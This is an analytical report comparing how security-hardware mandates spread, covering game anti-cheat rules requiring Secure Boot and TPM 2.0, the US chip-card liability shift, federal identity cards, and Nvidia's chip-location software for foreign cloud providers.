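Google supports two open designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced the first commercial use of OpenTitan, in Chromebooks with a chip made by Nuvoton. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks*, Google was also deploying OpenTitan in its data centres and expected it to arrive there later in 2026. OpenTitan can be a separate chip that protects a whole machine, whereas Caliptra sits inside each processor and reuses some OpenTitan components.

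### What smaller buyers gain

The Open Compute Project wants these designs to spread beyond its largest members. Part of its mission is to make hyperscale innovations easy for everyone to use, according to a statement in Converge Digest. In 2020 an executive at Kameleon told Korolov that the earlier specification would give smaller data centres the same level of security as hyperscalers, although his company was selling a chip for that purpose.

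Smaller buyers benefit if suppliers sell the same silicon to all their customers. That is likely when the root of trust is a block inside a processor, since making a separate chip without it would cost more than leaving it in. A neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI accelerators, would then get the root of trust without asking for it, but it would not benefit from a chip that a hyperscaler designs and keeps for itself.

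The root of trust is harder to use than to buy. The owner needs software to request and check attestations, and a list of the measurements a healthy chip should produce. Owners may also want to install their own identity certificates, which CHIPS Alliance says has required a separate, proprietary integration for each vendor. A hyperscaler can assign engineers to that work. Until vendors support a common method, a small cloud company may leave the feature unused, as most early TPM owners did.

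## Conditions on use: PC games, payment cards and federal identity cards

Owners often leave security hardware unused, but a company that runs a service can refuse customers who do. In 2025, the publishers of Battlefield 6 and Call of Duty began refusing PC players who had not turned it on. Ten years earlier, the US government had pressed its agencies to set a similar requirement for employees' identity cards. The payment card networks were less strict. From October 2015, US shops could still read magnetic stripes, but a shop without chip equipment had to pay for some of the fraud that card issuers used to cover.

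### Secure Boot in Battlefield 6

EA's *Secure Boot Information* (4 August 2025) made Secure Boot a requirement for playing Battlefield 6 on a PC. Some cheats load while Windows is starting, which lets them hide from the game's checks. Secure Boot makes this harder. AntiCheatWard, a member of EA's anti-cheat team, told players in *Battlefield 6 Update* that EA could trust certain signals from a PC only when Secure Boot was on.

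EA tested the rule that month in an open beta, a free trial before the game's October release. Secure Boot use rose from 62.5% to 92.5% during the beta, according to *Battlefield 6*, a post by EA community manager EA_Leeuw. About a month after release, 1.5% of PC players still could not turn on Secure Boot.

New PCs can't account for a change that fast. If PCs last six years on average, owners replace about 1.4% of them each month. Nearly all the players who gained Secure Boot must have already had it in their firmware and turned it on. As the earlier arithmetic suggested, activating a feature on existing PCs can be much faster than replacing them.

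EA's percentages do not show how many players turned on Secure Boot, because the share also rises when players without it leave. If nobody left, four-fifths of the players who lacked Secure Boot turned it on. About 86% of them would have had to leave to produce the same rise if nobody turned it on. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since EA thanked players for enabling Secure Boot and gave them a tank decal in the game. The 1.5% figure also understates the problem if it leaves out people who never bought the game because their PC could not run it.

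More than a third of players had Secure Boot off 13 years after Windows 8. Many players build their own PCs, which Microsoft's certification rule did not cover, and an owner could upgrade to Windows 11 without turning Secure Boot on.

The share of gaming PCs running Windows 11 gives some idea of how many had the hardware. GameLuster's *Valve Says 67.74% of Steam Users Are Now on Windows 11* reports that Windows 11 ran on 54.96% of PCs in the December 2024 survey by Steam, the largest PC game shop, and on 70.83% a year later. Most of those machines would have had TPM 2.0 and firmware that supports Secure Boot, as would some of the PCs still on Windows 10. The survey is voluntary, so these shares are approximate.

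EA listed TPM 2.0 and two Windows memory protections among the game's system requirements, but a month after release it was not yet enforcing them.

It is harder to tell whether the rule reduced cheating. The share of matches without a cheater rose from 93.1% at the start of the beta to nearly 98% at the end, but EA was also improving its detection software and banning cheaters during those weeks. The company said cheaters can get around Secure Boot, though the attempt may help EA find them.

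### Call of Duty's gradual enforcement

Activision, which publishes Call of Duty, required both TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot, but the rule took longer to take effect than the company's announcements suggested. The dates come from a series of bulletins that began with Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025), except for the last row, which comes from the support page *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 and Secure Boot for Call of Duty*.

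| Date | Rule for PCs without both features |
| --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Players see a notice but face no penalty |
| October 2025 | Activision declares both features compulsory for the Black Ops 7 beta |
| November 2025 | The requirement continues at the game's release, with checks by Microsoft's servers |
| December 2025 | Activision extends the requirement to Warzone, which is free to play |
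| February 2026 | A stricter check applies before ranked matches |
| April 2026 | Players see a warning that failing the check will soon limit what they can play |
| June 2026 | Players can use only one playlist in each game |
| By October 2026 | Players cannot play Modern Warfare 4 online at all |

In September 2025 Activision wrote that PCs without these features would not be able to play Black Ops 7 in the beta or at release. In April 2026 it was still telling players who failed the check to fix the problem so that they could "continue playing without interruption", so many of them must have been playing all winter. Measuring the mandate's effect from November 2025 would therefore date it about seven months too early.

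The check is a form of attestation. Microsoft's Azure servers are the verifier, and Activision is the relying party, which decides where the player may play. Activision prefers this to a local check, in which the game inspects the PC by itself, because a cheat running on the PC can falsify the result.

Remote attestation also exposed faults that a local check might have missed. Some AMD firmware TPMs returned an error, so the PC failed attestation even when its owner had turned the TPM on and Windows reported it as working. The owner then needed new firmware from the motherboard maker. MSI and ASRock were releasing updates in September 2025, but some manufacturers had none yet. Activision's support page later listed certain Intel firmware versions that might also need updating. So a change that should have taken a few minutes could depend on a company that had no support contract with the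 player.

Before release, Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) said that most players would not need to change anything. In February 2026, Activision (2026) repeated that most of its players' PCs already complied. It does not seem to have published a percentage, so EA's figures remain the best measure of how quickly players respond. By June, Activision was calling the group that had not passed "small" and gave this as its reason for offering that group so few playlists. Some players no longer in that group may have fixed their PCs, but some may have stopped playing.

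### What the rule cost players

Players had to do most of the setup themselves. On an older installation of Windows, turning on Secure Boot can require turning off disk encryption, converting the disk to a newer partition format and then changing the firmware's startup mode. A mistake can leave the PC unable to start. Activision published guides for the ten motherboard brands most common among its players and a program that finds the problem, but the company disclaimed responsibility for any damage. Motherboard makers paid for the firmware updates, and the publishers paid for support staff and risked losing customers.

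Activision's support page lists much the same processor requirements as Windows 11. A player whose processor is too old cannot comply by changing a setting, and has to buy a new processor and often a new motherboard, which may cost much more than the game.

Players who refuse the check lose access to the game, or to most of it in Black Ops 7 and Warzone. Since June 2026, players who fail have been limited to a single-map playlist in Black Ops 7 and a casual mode in Warzone. They also cannot be matched with console players or players whose PCs passed. If one member of a group fails, the whole group fails, which puts social pressure on that member to comply. The pressure grows as more of their friends pass, much as the benefit of adoption grows with the number of adopters in Ozment and Schechter's model.

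In *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud*, Sims lists Battlefield 6 and Call of Duty among the games that do not run on the Steam Deck, a handheld PC that uses Linux. Linux players cannot fix this by changing a setting. The hardware rule is only part of the reason, since these games also rely on anti-cheat drivers that run in the Windows kernel.

Riot Games had earlier tried a similar rule, requiring TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot on Windows 11 PCs, which critics expected cheaters to defeat (Windows Central, *Valorant's Windows 11 TPM gambit*). In 2026 it added a reward for players with a recent version of Windows 11 and a longer list of security features, who can have Riot's anti-cheat driver run only while they play instead of from the moment the PC starts. TweakTown's *Vanguard no longer has to run at startup* reports that about 35% of players already qualify. That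 is far below EA's 62.5%, presumably because a PC must have every feature on Riot's list.

### The liability shift for chip cards

A magnetic stripe always gives a shop the same data, so a thief who copies the stripe can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so copying one code does not help a thief make another payment. This protection works only if the card has a chip and the shop's terminal can read it. Chip cards therefore faced the same deadlock as early TPMs. Banks had little reason to issue them while few shops could read them, and shops had little reason to buy terminals while few customers carried the cards.

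Visa announced in August 2011 that, from October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card used in a shop would fall on whichever side had not adopted the chip.

| Card that the thief copied | Shop's terminal | Who pays for the counterfeit fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Card issuer, as before |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Card issuer |
| Has a chip | Stripe only | Shop, through its bank |
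| Has a chip | Reads chips | Card issuer |

Only the third row changed, but the change affected both issuers and shops. Once an issuer sent out a chip card, the shop bore the loss from any counterfeit of that card used at an out-of-date terminal. This gave issuers a reason to move first, and each new chip card made it riskier for shops to keep old terminals.

A shop gains by upgrading if LT > C, where L is the yearly counterfeit fraud it would otherwise pay for, T is how many years it expects to use the new terminal, and C is the cost of changing. With C = $500 and T = 5, for example, the upgrade pays for itself if the shop would otherwise lose more than $100 a year. Before the liability shift, L was zero, so upgrading was not worthwhile at any price. Afterwards, a jeweller had an obvious reason to upgrade, but a café that fraudsters ignored could sensibly keep its old terminal.

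### How quickly shops and banks moved

The figures for US shops and cards come from Visa's network, so they exclude other companies' cards. Most of the figures are from Visa (2019) and earlier Visa bulletins, but those for December 2016 are from PYMNTS's *Visa Finds Counterfeit Fraud Is Down 52 Percent*, which reports a Visa blog post.

| Date | Shop locations accepting chips | Share of US storefronts | Visa chip cards |
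| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2015 | 392,000 | About 8% (calculated) | 159 million |
| December 2016 | 1.81 million | 39% | 408.1 million |
| March 2018 | 2.9 million | 63% | 483.6 million |
| December 2018 | 3.1 million | 68% | 511.1 million |
| June 2019 | 3.7 million | 80% | 521 million |

The first share assumes that there were already about 4.6 million storefronts, the total that the later figures imply. If so, more than 90% of them missed the deadline despite four years' notice. Adoption then rose quickly, and a year after the shift Visa (2016) counted 36% of storefronts as accepting chip cards.

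The value of chip transactions rose from $4.8 billion in September 2015 to $59.4 billion two years later, according to PYMNTS.

If shops had replaced terminals only when they wore out, adoption would have been slower. Assuming that terminals last seven years on average and every new one accepts chips, the share would have risen from 8% to about 46% by June 2019, not 80%. Many shops must have replaced their terminals early or activated chip readers they already owned.

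Adoption also sped up. In the first 15 months after the shift, about a third of the storefronts that did not accept chips began to do so. In the next 15 months 39% of the remaining storefronts did, and in the 15 months after that, 46% of those still left did. One likely reason is that counterfeiters moved to the shops where copied cards still worked, which raised L for every shop that had waited. Terminals and software may also have become cheaper or easier to install.

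Chip card adoption, by contrast, rose quickly and then slowed. Chip cards made up roughly 22% of Visa's US cards in September 2015, judging by its later totals, 67% by March 2018 (Visa 2018) and 72% by June 2019. Issuers had sent out most of the cards they were going to convert while many shops were still using the magnetic stripe.

The liability rule probably caused much of the shift to chip cards in shops, because few shops had switched before they became liable for fraud losses. Another cause was the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, which had already made banks and shops more worried about fraud. A group of shops that the rule did not yet cover would be a good test of its effect, and fuel pumps come close to such a group.

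### The delayed deadline for fuel pumps

The card networks gave filling stations until October 2017, two years longer than shops, to put chip readers in their pumps. Fitting a reader to a pump costs more than replacing a counter terminal, and some older pumps need replacing altogether. In December 2016, with suitable equipment and software still scarce, Visa and Mastercard moved the date to October 2020. During the pandemic they moved it again, to April 2021.

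Until then, the issuer kept paying for counterfeit fraud at a pump, even if the card had a chip. The liability rule did not penalize station owners for waiting, and those who bought early had spent money before they needed to. Postponing a deadline also makes the next one less believable, as PC makers found when Microsoft cancelled its TPM rule for 2015.

Pumps had a different deadline from shops, but they were also harder to upgrade. Some of their delay would have happened under any rule, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline.

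### What happened to card fraud

Visa's 2019 bulletin reports that counterfeit fraud in March 2019 was 87% lower than in September 2015 at shops that had finished upgrading, and 62% lower across all US merchants. Six months earlier, the declines had been 80% and 48% (Visa (2018)).

The two 2019 figures give a rough idea of where the remaining fraud was. If fraud had stayed constant at merchants that had not finished upgrading, the upgraded merchants must have accounted for about 71% of all counterfeit fraud in 2015 (0.62/0.87 ≈ 0.71). If their original share was larger, fraud rose at the other merchants, and if it was smaller, fraud fell there too.

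The 87% figure also does not cover every shop that could read a chip. In 2016, Visa counted a location as accepting chips if it had completed one chip payment in the past 30 days, but its fraud comparison used shops with much higher chip use. Shops with serious fraud problems had the most reason to finish switching to chips early, so their fraud may have had more room to fall.

Chips do little against fraud other than counterfeiting. Visa's rate for all card-present fraud fell by 40%, much less than the rate for counterfeit fraud alone, since a chip does not by itself stop a thief from using a stolen card. A chip also does nothing when someone types a card number into a website. The Federal Reserve's payments study found that in-person fraud fell from 2015 to 2016 while remote fraud grew. The rise of online shopping would have caused some of that growth anyway, but criminals who could no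 longer sell counterfeits also had a reason to move online.

Issuers paid for the new cards, and shops paid for terminals, software and installation. PYMNTS reported that 82% of the merchants that had introduced chip terminals by the end of 2016 were small or medium-sized. Even so, the average location with chip terminals took in about one and a half times as much as the average location without them. Locations with chip terminals made up 39% of all locations at that point and handled 49% of payment volume.

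A shop that refused to upgrade could still take cards, and its customers might not have noticed. It only took on the risk of paying for counterfeit-card fraud, so a shop with little fraud could keep its old terminal for years at almost no cost. This is probably one reason a fifth of storefronts still did not accept chip cards almost four years after the liability shift.

### Federal identity cards before 2015

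The US government had already given its staff chip cards for identification. In August 2004, President George W. Bush signed Homeland Security Presidential Directive 12 (HSPD-12), which mandated a common identity card for federal employees and contractors. Agencies had to require the card, as far as practicable, for entering buildings and logging in to computers.

The resulting Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card stores cryptographic keys on its chip. To log in, an employee inserts the card and types a PIN, and the chip proves that it holds the right key without revealing it. Someone who has stolen only a password cannot log in this way. However, an agency can issue the card only as a badge and still let its staff log in with passwords.

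The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2011 that agencies had made substantial progress in issuing federal identity (PIV) cards but only limited progress in using them for computer access. It urged agencies to give this use a higher priority. From that year, agencies published quarterly figures on strong authentication, which means logging in with a PIV card or something comparable. Adoption stalled at 42% of civilian users in 2014, according to JD Supra's *White House Cyber Sprint Results Are In*.

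HSPD-12 had the same weakness as the Defense Department's TPM memo. An agency could finish buying and issuing cards and report that it had done so, but using them meant installing card readers, changing old software that accepted only passwords, and dealing with employees who had left their card at home. The phrase "as far as practicable" gave agencies a reason to delay this work.

### The 2015 sprint

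In 2015 the government disclosed that attackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which holds federal staff records. SecureIDNews' *‘Cyber Sprint’ dramatically increases PIV usage* (2015) attributed one of the breaches, which exposed more than 4 million records, to a contractor's compromised login. On 12 June, federal chief information officer Tony Scott began a 30-day "Cybersecurity Sprint", led by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

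According to the White House's *Modernizing Federal Cybersecurity* (2015), the order required agencies to fix critical software flaws immediately, identify their most valuable systems, limit the number of privileged users, and speed up the use of PIV cards or another form of strong authentication. Privileged users are administrators and others with unusually wide access, so their passwords are the most useful to steal. Agencies had to report their progress on authentication within 30 days.

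Strong authentication rose from 42% to 72% among all civilian users and, as FCW's *After the cyber sprint* (2015) reported, from 33% to 75% among privileged users. Fourteen large civilian agencies beat Scott's goal of 75%, and ten fell short. An official quoted in Federal News Network's *The impact of two-factor authentication on security* (2015) gave increases of 65, 66 and 78 percent at agencies such as Labor, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These are presumably percentage points, since the same article describes the rise from 42% to 72% as 30 percent.

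No agency can issue cards to most of its staff in a month, so increases of that size must have come mainly from people who already had cards. Agencies could change account settings to refuse a password alone. As with Battlefield 6, the hardware had spread slowly under one rule, and a later condition required its use.

The official figures slightly exaggerate the speed. They compare July with the previous quarterly report, and FCW dates that baseline to April, so some of the increase may have come before the sprint began. The figures also count alternatives to the PIV card, although OMB's *Annual Report* describes the whole increase as PIV use. The Defense Department took part, but the White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century* leaves it out of the civilian total because its size could change the overall rate.

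Even so, the earlier stall makes it likely that most of the rise came from the sprint or the breach that prompted it. Their effects are harder to separate, since the breach gave agency heads a reason to act whatever Scott ordered, and his order might have had less effect in a year without a breach. The requirement was old, and agencies had been publishing their progress since 2011, but the 30-day deadline a senior official gave them in June 2015 to show results was new.

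Progress on the sprint's other goals is harder to judge. JD Supra notes that the July report gave results for authentication but not for fixing software flaws, scanning for attacks or reducing the number of privileged users.

Adoption of strong authentication slowed after the sprint. According to OMB, use reached 81% on 16 November, so about a third of the remaining users switched in the four months after July. The accounts left until last were probably the most difficult to switch, such as those for old systems that could not read a card.

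Agencies paid for the cards, readers and software changes, and their technical staff did the work at short notice. An agency that missed the target faced public embarrassment and attention from the White House, but no automatic fine or loss of budget. Individual employees had much less choice, because once an agency required the card for an account, an employee who refused to use it could not log in to do their job.

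## Which kind of mandate moved the installed base fastest

Most federal employees had an identity card years before most of them logged in with one, so the programme was fairly quick at issuing cards but very slow at getting them used. The table therefore gives separate times for new shipments, for having a feature and for using it. Times run from the day a rule took effect or its final deadline passed. "Already so" means more than half complied before that day, and an empty cell means nobody seems to have published a figure.

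| Mandate | Kind | Lead time | Most new shipments complied | Half of those in use had it | Half switched it on or used it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure Boot, Windows 8 | Certification | 13 months | At once, for certified client PCs | | | Text of the rule; no shipment count |
| TPM 2.0, Windows 10 | Certification | 16 months | | Within 5 years 2 months | Within 5 years 2 months | Large survey, business PCs only |
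| TPM 2.0, Windows Server | Certification | 6 months | | | Not within 21 months (2.35%) | Same survey |
| TPM 1.2, Defense Department | Procurement | None | Already so, or nearly | | | Trade press and sellers; no audit |
| Azure Integrated HSM | Procurement, own design | About 2 months | During 2025 | | | Microsoft's statements |
| Federal identity cards | Government order for its own staff | 4 years 2 months | | Within 8 months | About 6 years 8 months | Official counts |
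| Federal log-in sprint, 2015 | Condition of use | None | | Already so | 1 to 3 months | Agencies' own reports |
| TPM 2.0, Windows 11 | Condition of use | 3 months | | Already so | Already so | Same survey as Windows 10 |
| Secure Boot, Battlefield 6 | Condition of use | 3 days | | | Already so (62.5%) | Publisher's figures, players only |
| US chip cards | Liability | 4 years 2 months | | Cards 15 months, shops 21 months | During 2018 | Card networks' counts |

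Call of Duty and Caliptra are missing because there are no public figures to enter for them.

The identity card date comes from Nextgov's *Gov ID card program enters new phase* (2009), which reported that 58.6% of the 4.6 million government employees who needed a card had one by the end of June 2009. For payment cards, EMVCo's *Worldwide EMV Chip Card Deployment and Adoption* (2020) covers all the large networks, which own EMVCo, not just Visa. Its earlier figures show that chips were in 26.4% of US cards in 2015 and 52.2% in 2016. Shops took a little longer to reach half. Visa counted 44% of storefronts accepting chips in March 2017, and the growth rate in Digital Transactions' *Some 2.5 Million, Or 55%, of All Merchant Locations Now Accept EMV* implies that half did by that June.

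### New shipments

Certification appears to have moved the installed base fastest. Judging by the wording of Microsoft's rule, Secure Boot went from almost no PCs to every certified Windows 8 client PC in 13 months.

The TPM is a useful comparison because Microsoft left it optional on most PCs in those years, as the Trusted Computing Group acknowledged in its account of Windows 8 security. The manufacturers, PCs and customers were the same as for Secure Boot. Business PCs had carried TPMs for years, while Secure Boot was new in 2012. Yet in 2016 CIO still described low-cost PCs as the exception to the spread of TPM 2.0, although certified low-cost PCs had been shipping with Secure Boot for more than three years. Cost explains some of the difference, because Secure Boot never needed an extra chip. But by 2016 a TPM didn't need one either, so the mandate probably explains much of it.

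Certification was much less effective for servers, where Microsoft let existing platforms continue without TPM 2.0. A certification mandate changes shipments quickly only if manufacturers replace their models often or the rule also covers existing models.

Centralised buying can be as fast as certification within the buyer's own orders. Microsoft says all new Azure servers had its key-protection chip within about a year of the announcement. But Microsoft had designed the chip before announcing it, so the two-month lead time in the table doesn't show how long a supplier would need. Much less adoption can be credited to the Defense Department's rule, because nearly all business PCs on sale already complied with it.

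### Machines in use

Measuring the time to reach half the installed base favours rules that began when adoption was already well advanced. A fairer measure is the percentage by which the group without the feature shrank in a given period. The table uses the fastest full calendar year for US cards and shops.

| Group without the feature | Before | After | Period | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
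| Battlefield 6 players with Secure Boot off | 37.5% | 7.5% | At most 11 days | 80% |
| Federal civilian users without strong authentication | 58% | 28% | 1 to 3 months | 52% |
| Federal employees without an identity card | 90% | 41.4% | 13 months | 54% |
| US payment cards without a chip | 73.6% | 47.8% | 12 months | 35% |
| US storefronts that did not accept chips | 61% | 41% | 12 months | 33% |
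| Business workstations without a working TPM 2.0 | 47.5% | 25.2% | 2 years | 47% |
| Physical servers without a working TPM 2.0 | 98.5% | 97.7% | 1 year | 1% |

SecureIDNews' *HSPD-12 Roundup* provides the starting point for identity cards, reporting that 3% of government employees had a card on 1 March and 10% on 1 June, apparently in 2008. The later storefront figure comes from Digital Transactions' *Nearly 60% of U.S. Storefronts Are Now Accepting Chip Cards*.

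Identity cards spread fastest, excluding the top two rows, where people mostly switched on or began using something they already had. This supports the hypothesis that centralised buying moves a buyer's own fleet fastest, but a card is much easier to replace than a computer, and the government could issue one without waiting for anything else to wear out.

The computer cases do not show which kind of mandate worked fastest, because Microsoft has published no figure for the whole Azure fleet and the Defense Department published none for TPMs. When all new machines comply, a central buyer changes its fleet faster than other owners only if it retires old machines early, adds the feature to them or is growing quickly. Cloud companies have grown quickly, so their fleets may well have changed faster than the PC market, but no measurements confirm this.

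Much of the apparent advantage of cards over PCs also comes from long lead times, which let issuers prepare. Counting from the announcement, identity cards took up to 4 years 10 months to reach half of federal employees, and chip cards took about 5 years 4 months to make up half of US payment cards. Counting from Microsoft's presentation in March 2015, working TPM 2.0 took up to 6 years 7 months to reach half of business PCs. The order stays the same, but the gaps are much smaller than in the first table.

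### Features switched on

Conditions of use moved the installed base by far the fastest, at a speed no rule about new machines could have approached. EA published its Secure Boot requirement on 4 August 2025. Early access to the Battlefield 6 beta began on 7 August, according to New Game Network's *Battlefield 6 Beta Blocks 330,000 Cheating Attempts in Early Access* (2025), and the second beta weekend ended on 17 August, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Battlefield 6 studio says it prevented 330,000 cheating attempts*. Four-fifths of the gap therefore closed in at most 11 days, though some of that may be due to players giving up.

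The liability rule was much slower because a chip payment requires both a chip card and a terminal that reads it. At the end of 2016, 52.2% of US cards had chips and 39% of storefronts accepted them. If every card had been equally likely to be used at any storefront, about 20% of in-person payments would have used a chip. The actual share was 18.61%, according to Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards*. Digital Transactions reports that the share rose to 41.2% in 2017 and 53.5% in 2018. It reached 63% in 2019. By then the share exceeded the estimate based on random use, probably because busy shops and frequently used cards had converted first.

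The bank cards and the federal identity cards are a good comparison because both programmes put chips on cards and had a lead time of 4 years 2 months. Each reached half of its intended holders within 15 months of the deadline. Half of in-person card payments used the chip within about three years of the liability shift, but federal staff took more than twice as long to reach the same point with log-ins. Route Fifty's *HSPD-12 at 10 years* (2014) reports that most civilian agencies had given cards to at least 80% of their workers by March 2013. Yet nine of 24 agencies still had zero use of the cards for network access (Route Fifty, *HSPD-12*, 2014).

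A shop that did not accept chip cards could lose money on a counterfeit card. An agency that let staff keep using passwords faced no comparable loss, and GAO observed in 2008 that OMB had emphasised issuing the cards over using them. Chip payment was also easier to adopt, since shoppers only had to insert the card, while agencies had to adapt old software. The liability rule would therefore probably have looked faster even with equal enforcement.

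TPM 1.2 under procurement and TPM 2.0 under certification are harder to compare. About four years after the Defense Department's memo, Sprague estimated that owners were using 1 to 2 percent of the TPMs in business PCs. About five years after Microsoft's Windows 10 rule, just over half of business workstations had a working TPM 2.0. The second figure includes working TPMs that no software uses, and Sprague's estimate covered all owners, most of whom the memo did not bind.

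TPMs had also become cheaper and easier to set up between the two rules, and Microsoft required manufacturers to ship them switched on, which the 2007 memo did not. This requirement had little to do with who issued the rule, since a buyer can demand an active TPM as easily as a platform owner can. The two rules are therefore better evidence that turning a feature on by default speeds adoption than that certification works faster than procurement.

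### What explains the differences

There are too few cases for any statistical method to separate the causes, and the likely causes tend to occur together. For example, every condition of use in the table applied to people who mostly had the hardware already and would lose something they wanted if they refused.

In two cases, the consequences of refusing became more serious while the hardware requirement stayed the same. Use of the federal cards jumped during the 2015 sprint among largely the same staff, and business use of Windows 11 rose sharply as the end of free Windows 10 updates approached. Neither case isolates the effect of those consequences, since the sprint followed a serious breach and companies were also buying new PCs. Even so, the consequences of refusing probably explain more about how quickly the hardware was activated than any factor except already having it.

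The consequences of refusing vary widely with the kind of mandate. A Battlefield player who refuses cannot play, while a Defense Department buyer only had to write a justification.

Market share matters a great deal for getting security hardware shipped and much less for getting it turned on. Microsoft could change what PC makers built because nearly all of them sold Windows machines. The Defense Department bought far too few PCs to do the same alone. EA controlled only its own game, but it didn't need to persuade any manufacturer because each player decided separately whether to change a setting.

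Using existing silicon shortens the wait at every stage. This is a major reason Secure Boot reached products much sooner than Caliptra, which needed new chips.

Exemptions can cancel most of a rule's effect while the rule still looks just as strict. The server rule is the clearest example, followed by the postponed deadline for fuel pumps.

Who pays seems to matter mainly when the payer gains nothing from complying. Officials told GAO in 2011 that a lack of funding had slowed the use of identity cards, and GAO also found that agencies lacked procedures for staff without cards. Payment card issuers paid for new chip cards, but each card shifted some fraud losses to shops with old terminals. PC makers could pass the small cost of a TPM on to customers, who never saw it as a separate item.

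### Research on whether buyers can pull a market

The PC cases provide little evidence that a large buyer can change what other customers get, but construction provides better evidence. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examines 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008, some of which required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED. It tests whether private developers in the cities with this requirement then adopted LEED sooner, although it did not apply to them.

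Cities with green politics may attract green developers even without a purchasing rule, so Simcoe and Toffel's NBER paper, *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, compares each city that had a rule with similar cities that did not. It matches cities on measures such as population, income and votes on environmental ballot proposals, and leaves out seven cities because they also regulated private buildings. LEED spread nearly twice as fast among private developers in the cities with purchasing rules.

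In cities that had no such rule but bordered one that did, private developers also adopted LEED faster than in similar cities elsewhere. More architects, contractors and other professionals there obtained LEED accreditation, too. This suggests that the rules gave local professionals a reason to learn the standard, and that private developers nearby could then hire them.

The study also tested whether developers and professionals had been waiting for each other. It used purchasing rules in distant cities to isolate changes in the number of accredited professionals, and the amount of new construction to isolate changes in developers' demand. Each side's adoption increased the other's. Ozment and Schechter modelled the same kind of deadlock, and government purchasing seems to have helped break it here.

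The effect was no larger in greener cities, although it should have been if the rules worked mainly by raising awareness. If anything, it was somewhat larger in big cities, which counts against the idea that the rules mainly lowered suppliers' prices.

The study's matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, and the study tracked developers' registrations of projects, which come two or three years before certification. Cities averaged only 1.64 private registrations over the eight years, so "nearly twice as fast" is a change from a low base.

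Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government buys little, where adopters gain few direct benefits, or where the technology is already mature. All three conditions applied to the Defense Department's TPM rule in 2007, so the California result is compatible with the rule having had almost no effect on other buyers. The result is more encouraging for cloud companies, which buy a large share of data-centre chips.

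They also cite Corts (2010), who found a similar effect in fuel. Government purchases of cars that could run on petrol or ethanol led local filling stations to supply more ethanol.

In 1983 the Defense Department published computer security criteria, known as the Orange Book, that graded systems from D, the lowest, to A1. Class C2 required ordinary controls, such as letting a file's owner decide who could open it and recording users' actions. Classes B and A added stricter design requirements and restrictions based on security labels. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes a 1987 policy that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92".

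Judging by Lipner's yearly totals, evaluators completed 24 evaluations across all classes from 1984 to 1991 and 52 from 1992 to 1998. The yearly number peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the policy's target date. Lipner, who had reviewed the criteria before publication, concludes that the policy worked "by default". Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems for evaluation, so a government customer could hardly avoid buying one that had passed.

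The rise does not show how much the policy changed the products. The National Academies reported that a significant number of systems on the market in 1990 already had C2-style access controls, compared with almost none in 1980. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the features anyway. He also notes that when researchers began publishing products' weaknesses in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others.

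The higher classes had the opposite result, with only 15 of the 76 evaluations at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product, and IBM gave its B2 system away to a consulting firm. The government had described what it wanted in detail but had not committed to buying enough of it. Vendors would adjust a standard product for the government, but they needed enough buyers to justify a separate high-security product.

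### Mandates that failed

A comparison of well-known mandates will overstate how fast mandates change the installed base, because platform owners cancel rules that suppliers cannot meet. Nobody records the rules that a company considered but never issued, so the comparison leaves those out too.

Microsoft's abandoned TPM deadline of January 2015 is the best example, but Microsoft also dropped other planned requirements. In July 2013, PC Perspective's *New Hardware Certification Requirements for Windows 8.1 Coming in 2014 and 2015* reported that any PC with Wi-Fi would also need Bluetooth from 2014. Microsoft deleted that rule in December 2013, before it took effect. Of the 28 rules in the December list, Microsoft removed 15 and weakened or otherwise changed the rest.

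Certification has therefore succeeded in one of two attempts to get TPM 2.0 into ordinary PCs. It took up to 8 years 4 months for half of business PCs to have a working TPM 2.0, counting from the first announcement in June 2013 instead of March 2015.

Government orders more often stay in force while agencies ignore them. None of the eight agencies that GAO reviewed met the October 2007 goal for issuing identity cards to staff with 15 years' service or less. The Department of Homeland Security did even worse. Its inspector general found that by September 2009, nearly 11 months after the final deadline, it had issued 15,567 cards for a workforce of about 250,000 employees and contractors, or 6% (DHS OIG, 2010). The inspector general blamed insufficient funding and the low priority that managers gave the programme. The government-wide average hides such failures, and there is no reason to expect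 a rule for private firms to fail less often unless somebody enforces it.

Selection affects conditions of use differently. A game publisher can check how many of its customers would meet a requirement before announcing it, and it has little reason to exclude most of them. EA and Activision both started with most of their players already compliant. Publishers that saw worse figures and waited do not appear in the table. The 11-day result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a service required a feature that only a tenth of its users had. Most of them would have to buy new hardware, and many would probably leave.

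## Nvidia's requirement that foreign cloud providers report where chips are

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that monitors GPUs and records where they are. The software probably covers only a small part of the GPUs in use, whereas most Battlefield 6 players already had Secure Boot on before EA required it. Complying should still be fairly easy, because Fleet Intelligence is free and runs on chips that neoclouds already own.

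### From optional monitoring to a requirement

Nvidia first presented the software as a way to keep GPUs running. In its December 2025 launch post, the company promised an opt-in service that would warn of power spikes, hot spots and failing parts. Reuters reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location, according to PC Guide. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that an optional tool might do little to stop smugglers.

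Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, after trials with cloud companies such as Lambda and IREN. In its announcement, Nvidia still described the product as a maintenance tool and did not mention export controls.

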